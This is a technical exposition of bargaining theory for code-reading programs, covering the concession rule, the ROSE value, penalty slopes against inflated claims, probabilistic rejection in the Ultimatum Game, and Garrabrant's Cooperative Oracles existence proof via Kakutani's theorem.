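If both programs contain the same bargaining solution, such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they can compute an efficient deal without reporting claims, and no surplus is lost. The difficulty is getting both players to adopt the same solution when different solutions favour different players, as in the example of the shared computer.

Agents that agree on a bargaining solution may still disagree about how to divide the surplus. Kıbrıs describes weighted versions of the Nash solution for agents with unequal bargaining power. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, divide a pie 0.6 to 0.4. An agent that wants 0.6 can therefore accept the Nash solution in principle and argue for weights that give it that share.

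A more recent answer is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", which dates from 2022 and aims to make bargaining less vulnerable to threats. When the frontier is a straight line on which one agent's loss equals the other's gain, the ROSE value is the average of two outcomes. In the first, one agent takes as much as it can without leaving the other worse off than with no deal, and the other gets whatever remains of the largest possible total. In the second, the agents swap roles.

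In the shared-computer example, if the first agent takes as much as it can, it gets 2 hours and the second gets none. If the second agent takes as much as it can use, each gets 1 hour. Averaging these two outcomes gives the first agent 90 minutes and the second 30, a third efficient answer that differs from both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

Under the ROSE value, an agent often gains nothing by making disagreement worse. Suppose two agents bargain over a pie worth 1, and the first can make the second lose 0.5 if they don't reach a deal. The Nash solution then gives the first agent 0.75, because it measures the second agent's gain from a worse starting point. The ROSE value still gives each agent half. This is a good reason to prefer it, but the agent with the threat would rather use the Nash solution. Even under the ROSE value, threats to hurt the other agent only if it refuses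 to concede can still benefit the agent that makes them. On some curved frontiers, several deals also qualify as ROSE solutions, so the agents may have to bargain again over which one to use.

Even agents that agree on every detail of a bargaining solution may disagree about its inputs. These are the agents' payoffs, and an agent can misstate its own. Kıbrıs shows how this works in the tariff negotiation. The Union can declare a payoff of 1 − t, which means it is neutral about risk, or √(1 − t), which means it dislikes risk. The candidate can declare t or √t. The table gives the tariff that the Nash solution selects for each pair of declarations.

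| | Union declares 1 − t | Union declares √(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate declares t** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Candidate declares √t** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The candidate wants a high tariff, so it does better by declaring t whatever the Union declares. The Union wants a low tariff and does better by declaring 1 − t. Both sides therefore act as if they don't mind risk, and the tariff is one half. If the candidate dislikes risk and the Union doesn't, honest declarations would have produced a tariff of one third. Kıbrıs reports more generally that, under the Nash solution, agents dividing a single good each do best to appear as tolerant of risk as possible, and they end up with equal shares. Concede-and-divide also produces an equal division, because in both cases the agents distort their reports until the differences between them no longer affect the outcome.

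### Bargaining over the leftover

The agents could also apply the concession rule first and then negotiate over the leftover. If both claim 0.6, each gets 0.4 from the rule, and they could then split the remaining 0.2. If they expect to split the leftover equally, the two steps together are equivalent to concede-and-divide, and each agent again does best by claiming everything.

Even a small chance of later bargaining restores this incentive. Under the concession rule alone, an agent neither gains nor loses by inflating its claim, so any chance of sharing the leftover makes inflating it profitable. Suppose the agents split the leftover evenly with probability 10% and otherwise leave it unused. If both claim half, there is no leftover and each gets 0.5. If the first agent claims everything instead, its average share rises to 0.525 and the second agent's falls to 0.025. The second agent has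 the same incentive, and if both claim everything, each gets only 0.05 on average.

Occasional sharing can therefore be worse than always sharing or never sharing. If the agents always share, inflated claims still lead to an equal split. If they never share, they have no selfish reason to inflate their claims. If they share only occasionally, they have a reason to inflate their claims but usually lose the surplus those claims put in dispute.

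Programs can commit not to bargain again, but their owners may find this commitment hard to keep. In the shared-computer example, the concession rule leaves the machine idle for 20 minutes. Once the programs have finished, the owners can see the idle time and would both benefit from dividing it. If they foresee this when they write their programs, they will write larger claims. Later bargaining is harmless only if expecting it does not change the original demands. This condition is important for the renegotiation programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues study.

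Negotiation also lets the agents threaten each other. When Armstrong proposed the concession rule in the discussion of *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, he noted that the agents could still negotiate improvements, for example by offering to moderate their claims together, but that such a negotiation could involve blackmail.

Under the rule, an agent loses unusually little by carrying out a blackmail threat. Suppose that both agents claim 0.6, and the first threatens to claim the whole pie unless the second lowers its claim to 0.4. If the second agent gives in, the first gets 0.6 and the second still gets 0.4. If the second refuses and the first carries out its threat, the second gets nothing, while the first still gets 0.4. So the first agent loses no pie by carrying out the threat, and the second loses none by complying. But the second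 agent can make the same threat. If both commit to their threats and neither gives in, they both claim the whole pie and get nothing.

A participant in the discussion replied that every system is vulnerable to this. Even under a random dictatorship, an agent can promise to be a more generous dictator if the other promises the same, or threaten to be a harsher one. This seems right, so removing the leftover would not remove the danger of threats. Still, a visible leftover gives both agents a reason to reopen the negotiation, and an agent that has agreed to negotiate is easier to threaten than one whose program has already finished.

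Another participant suggested giving the leftover to a third agent, Charlie. If Alice and Bob disagree, each receives what the other concedes and Charlie receives the rest. Nothing is wasted, and neither Alice nor Bob can increase their share by exaggerating. The proof for two agents doesn't rule this out, because Alice's and Bob's shares no longer have to add up to the whole pie.

This scheme is weak because Charlie profits from disagreement. If Alice raises her claim by 0.1, Bob loses 0.1 and Charlie gains 0.1. Charlie could bribe Alice with half of that gain, and both would be better off at Bob's expense. The participant suggested reducing the payouts to offset hard-to-hide bribes, or adding more agents to make bribery impractical. The scheme also needs someone who has no other part in the deal, so it fails if everyone has to reach an agreement together. It could work well for two agents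 who both trust an outside recipient, such as a charity, to refuse side payments.

### When agents hide facts

So far, the agents have known how much each deal is worth to both of them and have disagreed only about what is fair. Economists more often attribute lost surplus to private information. A seller knows the lowest price it would accept and a buyer knows the highest price it would pay, but neither knows the other's limit. Each can try to get a better price by misstating its own limit.

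Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem has no perfect solution when the two sides can't be sure that a profitable trade exists. If both sides must join voluntarily and the buyer must pay exactly what the seller receives, no trading procedure leads to trade in every case where the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

In the standard example, the seller's value c and the buyer's value v are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose both sides name a price in secret and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade only if v is at least 1/4 more than c.

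A seller with a value of 0.5 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 therefore fail to trade, because the seller asks for about 0.58 and the buyer offers only 0.55. Averaged over all cases, the possible gains from trade are 1/6 and the two sides realise 9/64, or about 84%. They realise this much while completing only 56% of the worthwhile trades because the trades they miss are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy achieves higher average gains in this example.

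Reading code could remove this kind of loss if it let agents verify the facts. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study agents that can reveal private information on condition that the other side has committed to using it in an agreed way. They show why the condition matters with an example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first country offers a split without knowing whether the second country's army is strong. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack, so it may keep them out. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little for a strong opponent to accept, and they fight.

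With conditional disclosure, the second country can reveal everything to a counterpart that has committed to a fair split and no attack. If the counterpart has committed to anything else, the second country reveals nothing and punishes the counterpart. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure under punishment, given what it knows. These outcomes include efficient ones that were impossible in earlier models because players had an incentive to lie about their information.

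There is also a version for programs that simulate each other. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, these programs sometimes cooperate without checking. A dishonest player can exploit this by switching to another program, but if the probability of cooperating without checking is 1% at each level of simulation, the player can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

These results assume a lot of transparency. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that an agent must show that the code it has shared governs its behaviour, and that sharing code might expose private information before the other side has met the conditions. They suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's code but send out only what the agents' commitments allow. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and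 that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies weaker transparency, where a program receives only a belief about its opponent's program.

Even after perfect disclosure, the agents must still agree on how to divide the gain. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) analyses an inventor who must disclose an idea to sell it but risks the buyer taking it for free. If agents for both sides meet inside secure hardware, the inventor's agent can disclose everything and the buyer pays a fixed share of the idea's value. This works if the agents serve their owners faithfully and the hardware is secure enough for the sum at stake. However, the fixed share follows from assuming that both agents use the Nash solution. DiGiovanni and Clifton also acknowledge that agents may still fail to cooperate when several efficient outcomes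 are arguably fair, unless they coordinate on one or are flexible about which they accept.

By reading another agent's code, an agent can learn its costs, its military strength or the quality of its invention, and can check these against the world. A claim about fairness is harder to check. The code may show that a program claims 0.8 of the pie, and perhaps that it sincerely considers 0.8 fair, but its owner may have chosen that program because a sincere claim to 0.8 was likely to win a large share.

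## Penalties that discourage inflated claims

Under the concession rule, an owner who writes a claim of 0.8 into its program gets the same share as one who writes 0.5. Exaggerating doesn't help the owner, but it hurts only the other side. Armstrong was answering a harsher proposal by Yudkowsky, who wanted an agent that asks for more than its counterpart considers fair to get less than if it had asked for the fair amount.

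### Unfair deals that hurt both sides

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* starts with a deal that an agent should refuse. In a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a counterpart offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the agent cooperates in all four. The agent would get 9 and the counterpart 14. Without a deal each would get 8, so the agent would gain 1 by accepting. But if it accepts such deals, counterparts that read its code would never offer it the 12 it would get from mutual cooperation.

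Yudkowsky's principle is that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than the agent considers fair. The deal (9, 14) fails this test because the other side gets more than it would at (12, 12).

In his example of an acceptable compromise, one player thinks (12, 12) is fair, the other thinks (11, 13) is fair, and they settle on (10, 11). The first player gets 2 less than it considers fair, but it can see that the second got 11 by holding out for 13, when it could have had 12 by accepting (12, 12). The second player can likewise see that the first got 10, when it could have had 11 by accepting (11, 13).

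The concession rule would give (11, 12), which is better for both players. It narrowly fails Yudkowsky's test, because the second player gets 12, exactly what the first player considers fair for it, and so loses nothing by asking for 13.

An agent can apply the principle with a list of deals, starting with the one it considers fair. Yudkowsky's example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), where the agent's own payoff comes first. Each step lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and the other agent's by 1. The other agent makes a similar list, starting from the deal it considers fair, and they look for a deal that both accept. Yudkowsky suggests that an agent might end its list well before the disagreement outcome if the remaining deals are too lopsided.

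Suppose the second agent thinks (97, 103) is fair and also gives up 2 at each step while the first loses 1. Its list continues with (96, 101), (95, 99) and (94, 97). The first agent's list also reaches (94, 97) after three steps, so they agree there. Each gets 6 less than it thinks is fair, although their ideas of fair differed by only 3.

### The penalty slope

A participant in the 2013 discussion replaced the list with a function that gives, for each payoff the agent might receive, the most it will let the other side have. The simplest such function is a straight line. On a pie of size 1, let the first agent accept a deal (x, y), with x no greater than its claim a, if

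y ≤ (1 − a) − s(a − x).

The first term on the right is the first agent's concession, and a − x is the amount by which the agent falls short of its claim. The penalty slope s is how much further the agent cuts the other's acceptable share for each unit of its own shortfall. When s = 0, the formula is the concession rule. Yudkowsky's list has a slope of one half, because the other side loses 1 for every 2 the agent loses. Two agents with that slope would also arrive at his (10, 11).

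The second agent's condition is the same with the roles exchanged. If both agents have the same claim and the same slope, the best deal that both accept gives them equal shares. Setting y equal to x at the limit gives

x = (1 − a) − s(a − x), so x = (1 − a(1 + s))/(1 − s).

The table shows what each agent gets when both claim 0.55 and when both claim 0.6.

| Penalty slope | Each agent's share, claims of 0.55 | Wasted surplus | Each agent's share, claims of 0.6 | Wasted surplus |
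|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.439 | 0.12 | 0.378 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.217 | 0.57 | no deal | 1 |

A slope of 0.1 adds little to the loss, but a slope of 0.5 triples it, because an agent whose share is cut penalizes the other more. If both agents claim 0.6, each starts with the 0.4 that the other concedes, 0.2 short of its claim. At a slope of 0.5, each cuts the other's share by half of that shortfall, to 0.3. Both are now 0.3 short, so the total cut from 0.4 rises to 0.15 and each share falls to 0.25. The shares continue to fall by smaller and smaller amounts until they reach 0.2.

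More generally, if the claims a and b overlap by v = a + b − 1, each agent receives v/(1 − s) less than it claims, and the wasted surplus is v(1 + s)/(1 − s).

A steep enough penalty also removes the guarantee of agreement. With claims of 0.6, the shares reach zero at a slope of 2/3. Above that, no deal satisfies both agents and they get the disagreement outcome. In the symmetric case the limit is (1 − a)/a, the agent's concession divided by its claim, so it is lower for more extreme claims. Two agents who each claim 0.9 can still agree at a slope of 0.1, but they get only about 0.01 each. *Cooperative Oracles* generalizes Yudkowsky's idea by using a set of acceptable outcomes for each player instead of a line.

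The two agents may also choose different slopes. An agent's penalty reduces its own payoff only if the other agent also has a penalty. For example, if both agents claim 0.6 and their slopes are 0.1 and 0, the first gets 0.4, just as it would under the concession rule, and the second gets 0.38.

### Why a few pushovers matter

Yudkowsky justified this extra loss by imagining a population of agents who can bargain only by simultaneously stating which deals they would accept. Most share one idea of what is fair, but a few would accept a worse deal. If agents lose nothing by inflating their claims against the majority, those few are enough to make inflation worthwhile for everyone. When two agents with inflated claims meet, they destroy a lot of value.

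For example, suppose that 99% of agents claim half the pie under the concession rule, and 1% accept whatever is left after the other's claim. An agent that claims the whole pie still gets the half that the 99% concede, and gets everything from the 1%. Its average share rises from 0.5 to 0.505. The gain is tiny, but nothing offsets it. If all of the 99% follow the same reasoning, they concede nothing to each other, and their average share falls to 0.01.

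Yudkowsky concluded that the penalty must be steep enough to outweigh the gains from exploitable agents, but he gave no figures. A simple model gives the required steepness. A fraction e of partners accept any claim, and the rest claim half with slope s. An agent with the same slope considers raising its claim from 0.5 to 0.5 + d.

- Against an exploitable partner, it gains d.
- Against a firm partner, the claims now overlap by d, so it gets 0.5 + d − d/(1 − s). This is sd/(1 − s) less than half.

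Its average gain is therefore

ed − (1 − e)sd/(1 − s),

which is negative exactly when s is greater than e. If 5% of partners are exploitable, a slope of just over 5% makes inflation unprofitable.

This calculation holds as long as the inflated claim leads to a deal with firm partners. If the claim is larger, the inflator gets nothing from them, which is even worse for it unless most partners are exploitable. The inflator can also drop its own penalty, which only adds to its loss. It then loses sd against each firm partner, and s must exceed e/(1 − e) to deter inflation. This changes the required slope only slightly when exploitable agents are rare. If 5% of agents are exploitable, the slope rises from 5% to about 5.3%, and if 20% are, it rises from 20% to 25%.

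A penalty can also offset the incentive to inflate claims that later bargaining creates. Without a penalty, even a 10% chance that the agents later split the leftover evenly makes inflated claims profitable. If both agents have the same penalty slope and would otherwise claim half, a slope of about 5.3% is enough to cancel this effect.

Penalties cause an extra loss whenever agents honestly disagree. In the earlier example, where half the population claims 0.5 and half claims 0.6, the concession rule realises 90% of the pie and gives both groups the same average share. The next table shows the results when penalties are added.

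| Penalty slope | Pie realised on average | Average share of an agent claiming 0.5 | Average share of an agent claiming 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.444 | 0.433 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

With a slope of 0.1, the moderate claim becomes the better one and the population loses about 2% of the pie, which looks like a worthwhile trade. A slope of 0.5, which Yudkowsky uses in his own examples, makes moderation much more attractive but wastes another fifth of the pie. That is hard to justify unless exploitable agents are common.

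The model assumes that an agent must choose one claim for all its partners. A program that can read its partner's code could instead claim half against firm partners and everything against exploitable ones. The number of exploitable agents then doesn't affect how it treats the firm ones, and each firm agent needs only a penalty large enough to leave the other side worse off for inflating its claim. Any penalty with a positive slope is enough if the other side cares only about its own share.

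### Pirates

One participant in the 2013 discussion at first agreed with Armstrong that the concession rule was better for both agents and that neither had an incentive to deviate from it. The participant then argued that this isn't enough. If an agent gets the same payoff whether it is generous or harsh to its counterpart, self-interest doesn't determine which it will be, and a slight error or a whim could decide the matter.

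The participant used "pirate" for an agent that picks the outcome best for itself and, among equally good outcomes, the one worst for the other side. Under the concession rule, a pirate facing an agent that claims half will claim the whole pie, because it still gets half and the other agent gets nothing. Under a penalty of any size, the inflated claim would lower the pirate's own share, so it claims half and both agents get half.

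Some agents might also give up a little of their own payoff to hurt the other side. Suppose such an agent values each unit the other loses at k units of its own. If it has no penalty of its own and faces a partner with slope s, raising its claim by d lowers its own payoff by sd and the partner's by d. It therefore refrains only if s is greater than k, whereas a tiny penalty is enough to deter pirates.

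The concession rule's weakness matters even if pirates seem too artificial to worry about, because ordinary self-interested agents can also threaten to claim the whole pie without losing anything themselves. With a penalty slope of 0.1 for the target and none for the threatener, if both agents claim 0.6, carrying out the threat cuts the threatener's share from 0.38 to 0.34. The threat is still possible, but the threatener now has to be willing to accept the smaller share.

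### Is the penalty itself blackmail?

The participant who raised the problem of pirates acknowledged that using Yudkowsky's penalties instead of the concession rule "seems to be pure blackmail". An agent that uses the penalties destroys part of the other side's payoff to make that side lower its claim.

The same participant still defended the practice, rejecting many cases of blackmail but making an exception when the target loses nothing by complying and the blackmailer loses little or nothing. Both conditions hold against an agent that follows the concession rule. The agent can lower its claim without lowering its own share, and the other side loses nothing by imposing the penalty.

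This defence works well if the target's claim was exaggerated or arbitrary, but it is less convincing if the target sincerely believes it deserves 0.6. Such an agent still loses no pie by complying, but it has to endorse a division it considers unjust, and the other agent benefits. Another participant pointed out that a harsher penalty gives others more reason to accept the agent's idea of fairness, but if two agents honestly disagree and both use penalties, both would be better off with none. The participant concluded that an agent that has reliably committed to ignoring blackmail should use no penalty.

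The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a claim is fair. If one agent claims b and has a positive slope, the other does best by claiming exactly 1 − b, whatever b is. Every efficient division is therefore an equilibrium, as in the Nash demand game, though small mismatches reduce payoffs far less than in that game. Suppose everyone expects the first agent in each pair to receive 0.8, and both agents use a slope of 0.1. A second agent that claims 0.5 gets about 0.17, but it would have received 0.2 by claiming 0.2.

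Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition of fairness, without claiming to derive the fair division, and asked how an agent should use it. In his view, the penalties give everyone a reason to adopt what he called the "Galactic Schelling Point". A Schelling point is an answer that people can converge on without communicating because it stands out. This is plausible for two similar agents dividing a pie equally. In the example of the shared computer, it is much less clear which division would stand out, because there are respectable arguments for both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

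### Pressure towards a smaller penalty

Several participants thought that capable agents would end up imposing almost no penalty. The participant who proposed the acceptance function noticed that each agent does best by making its own penalty as gentle as possible. When an agent's penalty cuts the other side's share, the other side falls further below its claim, and the other side's penalty then cuts the agent's share. If both agents keep reducing their penalties, each ends up with what the other concedes, minus a vanishingly small amount.

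The pressure on an agent to remove its own penalty is weak when penalties are already small. If both agents claim 0.6 and each has a slope of 0.1, an agent that removes its slope raises its share from 0.378 to 0.380. This calculation holds the other agent's claim fixed, but a penalty is meant to influence that claim. An agent that removes its penalty gains 0.002 in this encounter but may face larger claims in later ones. In a large population, most of that harm falls on other agents, so each agent has some reason to leave the punishing to others.

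The participant who introduced pirates used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that intelligent agents able to read each other's decision procedures perfectly would need only penalties close to zero, while agents with less reliable communication would need larger ones. The participant called punishment the "training wheels" of cooperation between agents with different ideas of fairness. This fits the population model. If programs can adapt their claims to each partner, any positive slope deters a selfish agent, but if they must choose a claim without knowing whom they will meet, the slope has to match the share of exploitable partners.

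Yudkowsky pointed out that a penalty must also leave the other side worse off after accounting for its other opportunities. A seller might respond to a low price by selling a buyer only half as many paperclips. This penalty fails if the buyer can get the other half from another seller at the same low price, because the buyer still gets everything it wanted for less money.

### Rejecting unfair offers at random

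So far, the agents have been able to reduce one side's share without changing the other's. This isn't possible in the Ultimatum Game, a standard experiment in which a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. The responder can't accept $4 and also reduce the proposer's $6 to $5.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggested that the responder reject unfair offers at random. If it thinks $5 each is fair and receives an offer of q, with q less than 5, it accepts with probability

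(5/(10 − q))^1.01.

Without the exponent of 1.01, the proposer would average exactly $5 whatever it offered. The exponent makes acceptance slightly less likely, so the proposer always averages a little less when it offers under $5. The responder accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time.

The table compares this rule with the acceptance rates that Yudkowsky cites from experiments on people.

| Offer to responder | Acceptance under the rule | Responder's average | Proposer's average | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average against people |
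|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $1.24 | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $0.55 | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers much more harshly than the rule does. Offering $3 instead of $5 costs a proposer about $1.65 on average against people, but only 2 cents against the rule. Yudkowsky suggests that this harshness could make sense if some responders are "doves" that accept low offers too readily. Suppose ordinary responders accept $3 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, while doves accept it with probability 90%, which gives $6.30. If more than 1 responder in 14 is a dove, a proposer that can't tell them apart does better offering $3 than $5. With 20% doves, the other responders would have to lower their acceptance rate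 to about 67% to remove this advantage. Exploitable partners create the same problem for the penalty slope.

Not all the human responders were harsh, though. Among people who scored highly on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers, 92% accepted an offer of $4. A proposer facing them would average $5.52 by offering $4 but only $4.95 by offering $5, so these responders were exploitable by Yudkowsky's standard.

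Random rejection is more wasteful than the concession rule. Suppose the proposer claims $6 of a $10 pie and the responder claims $5. The concession rule gives the proposer $5 and the responder $4 with certainty. Under the lottery, the proposer averages almost $5, but the responder averages only $3.33, because a rejection destroys the responder's $4 along with the proposer's $6. The concession rule discards only the contested dollar. On a pie of size 1, if the proposer claims a and the two claims overlap by v, the concession rule wastes v, while a lottery that holds the proposer's average payoff to exactly what the responder concedes wastes v/a on average.

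A participant in the 2013 discussion had already proposed a lottery of this kind. If the first player thinks (12, 12) is fair and the second demands (11, 13), the first accepts with probability 80%, and otherwise each gets 8. The second player then averages 12, the same as at (12, 12), and the first averages 10.4. Someone called this exploitable, because only the first player does worse than at (12, 12). The proposer answered that the second player gains nothing by its demand, and that the first could leave the second worse off by setting the probability slightly lower, which is the adjustment Yudkowsky's exponent makes.

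### When only a lottery will do

An agent needs the lottery whenever it can only accept or reject the whole deal. Yudkowsky compares the Ultimatum Game to the sale of a used car worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer. Suppose the buyer refuses to pay more than $5,300 and the seller thinks $6,500 is fair. At $5,300 the buyer would gain $2,700, but the seller thinks a gain of $1,500 is fair for the buyer. If the seller accepts with probability just under 56%, the buyer gains just under $1,500 on average and the seller gains about $167.

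Under the concession rule, the buyer would gain $1,500 and the seller a guaranteed $300. The buyer could pay $6,500 and the seller could keep $5,300, with the remaining $1,200 destroyed or given to someone else. This works only if the buyer is willing to pay the full $6,500. If the buyer will only pay $5,300, the seller can either sell at that price or not sell.

The Scheduling Game has a similar structure. Suppose the second principal considers it fair to toss a coin between Slot 1 and Slot 2, which gives each principal 2 on average. The first principal's program demands Slot 1, with payoffs (3, 1). If that program accepts a coin toss between Slot 1 and Slot 3, the first principal averages 2 and the second gets 1 for certain, as the concession rule prescribes. If it always picks Slot 1, the second principal's program can only join it there or miss the meeting. Joining with probability just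 under two thirds holds the first principal to just under 2 but leaves the second with about 0.67. An insisting program then does slightly worse than one that agrees to the fair coin toss, so the first principal has less reason to submit it. Two insisting programs would still miss the meeting.

*Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post about using the lottery in everyday life, describes an employee who tried it on a boss before a performance review. The employee promised to stay with probability 100% after the highest rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one, and 50% if put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. An employee can't partly quit, so a lottery was a natural choice, but the boss didn't see the roll. In a program game, the other side can at least read the rule that sets the probability, although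 it still needs some assurance that the draw follows that rule.

A rejection must also be final. Otherwise, the proposer should start with an unfair offer and make a fair one only if the responder refuses. If it first offers $1, which the responder accepts about 55% of the time, and offers $5 after a refusal, it averages about $7.21. To prevent this, the responder would have to refuse the second offer too, or consider the first offer when answering the second.

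Commenters on the post also objected that a fixed threshold already gives a rational proposer the same incentive, while a lottery may tempt an optimistic proposer to risk a low offer. This is true when both sides know and accept the same standard. When they honestly disagree, a responder with a fixed threshold of $5 rejects an offer of $4.99 and gets nothing, whereas the lottery still produces a deal more than 99% of the time.

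The other objection was that a proposer may have committed first. If it fixed an offer of $2 without considering the responder's rule, rejecting it can't change the offer and only costs the responder money. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* presents refusing $4 with probability 17% as part of a reputation for following a systematic policy. On this view, the responder's policy matters because proposers can anticipate it when they choose their offers, including offers they can't later change.

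Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a proposer facing a robot that rejects any offer below $9. The proposer should offer $9 with probability at most 55%, so the robot averages no more than $4.95 and its designer would have done better with a fair robot. But this applies only if someone designed the robot to win a larger share. A farmer has no reason to refuse a field's harvest because the yield seems unfair, since refusing won't increase the yield. A responder may find it hard to tell whether the other side was designed to win a larger share. Forum writers were still discussing in July 2026 whether rejecting unfair offers is itself a threat.

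## When several agents' acceptable outcomes are certain to meet

If two agents each claim 0.6 of a pie and their penalty slopes exceed two thirds, there is no deal they both accept. With more agents, it is harder to tell in advance whether such a deal exists, because what each one accepts may depend on what all the others do. Scott Garrabrant's forum series *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, gives a condition that guarantees any number of agents at least one outcome they all accept.

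### The condition on acceptance sets

Garrabrant considers a game in which each player has finitely many actions and may randomise over them independently of the other players. An outcome lists the probabilities each player assigns to its actions. Each player's acceptance set contains the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, though it may be exploiting someone else. The procedure picks an outcome that is efficient among those in every player's acceptance set.

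His first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players cooperate with probabilities p and q. The first player's payoff is 2q − p and the second's is 2p − q. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Suppose each player feels exploited if the other gets more than it does. The first then accepts the outcomes where p is at most q, and the second accepts those where q is at most p. Both accept any outcome where p = q, and full cooperation gives each player the highest payoff among these.

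An acceptance set has to come from a response rule. The rule takes an outcome and returns one or more choices of probabilities for the player's own actions. The player accepts an outcome exactly when its own part of that outcome is among the responses. In the example, the first player's rule returns the smaller of p and q, so the player accepts an outcome exactly when it cooperates no more than its opponent.

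The rule must meet three requirements:

- It always returns at least one response, so whatever the others do, the player has some way to act without feeling exploited.
- Whenever it returns two responses, it also returns every mixture of them. Mathematicians call such a set convex.
- It has a closed graph. If a series of outcomes approaches a limit, and responses to those outcomes approach a limit too, then the second limit is a valid response to the first. This rules out sudden jumps, unless the rule returns both ends of the jump at the point where it happens.

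The procedure takes the acceptance sets as given. *Cooperative Oracles* presents this as an advantage because each player only has to specify what is fair to itself, but it leaves the question of how to define fairness "wide open".

### Kakutani's theorem and the proof

The three requirements come from a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941. It concerns maps that assign a set of points to each point of a region. The region must be convex, so it has no holes or dents, and compact, which means it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity. If every assigned set lies within the region and the map meets the three requirements, at least one point, called a fixed point, belongs to the set assigned to it.

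For example, suppose a map on the numbers from 0 to 1 sends every number below 0.5 to 1 and every number above 0.5 to 0. If it sends 0.5 only to 0 and 1, it has no fixed point. But the second requirement means the map must also send 0.5 to everything between 0 and 1, which makes 0.5 a fixed point. The graph of a map that meets the requirements runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break, so it must cross the diagonal.

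John Nash used the theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, with a map that returns each player's best responses. Garrabrant's proof has the same form but uses acceptable responses. Let r be an outcome, and let f₁(r), …, fₙ(r) be the sets of responses that the n players' rules return. The combined map

r ↦ f₁(r) × … × fₙ(r)

returns every outcome that takes one response from each set. The possible outcomes form a compact convex region and the combined map inherits the three requirements, so it has a fixed point. At a fixed point, every player's own part of the outcome is among its responses, which is exactly what it means for every player to accept the outcome. The fixed points are therefore the intersection of the acceptance sets, and this intersection can't be empty.

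The intersection is also compact, and payoffs vary continuously, so some outcome in it maximises the first player's payoff. Among the outcomes that do this, some maximise the second player's payoff, and so on through the list of players. Any outcome that remains after the last step is efficient within the intersection, because an alternative that was at least as good for everyone would have to tie with it at every step and so couldn't be better for anyone. This order favours the first player, but we use it only to show that an efficient outcome exists. The procedure may choose a different one.

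### Efficient only among acceptable outcomes

Garrabrant's second example uses the same Prisoner's Dilemma, but each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each therefore considers 1.1 fair for itself and 0.8 fair for the other. Each also applies a penalty slope of 0.1, so the first player accepts payoffs U₁ and U₂ only if

0.8 − U₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U₁).

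Replacing U₁ with 2q − p and U₂ with 2p − q gives

p ≤ (40q + 23)/70.

The second player's condition is the same with p and q exchanged. The two conditions leave a kite-shaped region of acceptable outcomes, and both players' payoffs rise along its upper edges towards the corner where p = q. At that corner 70p = 40p + 23, so p = 23/30. Each player cooperates with a probability of about 0.77 and gets a payoff of about 0.77.

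Full cooperation would give each player 1, but neither accepts it. For example, the first player's limit on p is 0.9 when q is 1. The procedure searches for efficient outcomes only inside the kite, so it never compares its choice with full cooperation. Most of the loss comes from the disagreement itself, since even without penalties each player would get only the 0.8 that the other concedes. The penalty takes another 0.03, but because of it each player would do slightly better by accepting the other's idea of fairness, which would give it 0.8.

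Independent randomisation can cause a further loss. In the Scheduling Game, a shared coin toss between Slot 1 and Slot 2 gives each principal 2 on average. If the assistants toss separate coins, they miss half the meetings and the average falls to 1, no better than Slot 3. With independent randomisation, no outcome gives both principals an equal payoff above 1. The procedure can reach the better outcome only if the game includes a joint lottery.

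### Acceptance sets that break the condition

A player can't insist on an arbitrarily high payoff. Suppose the first player in the Prisoner's Dilemma accepts only outcomes that give it at least 0.5. If the second player always defects, the first gets at most 0, so it has no acceptable response and the rule fails the first requirement. The highest minimum it can insist on is 0, which it can guarantee by defecting.

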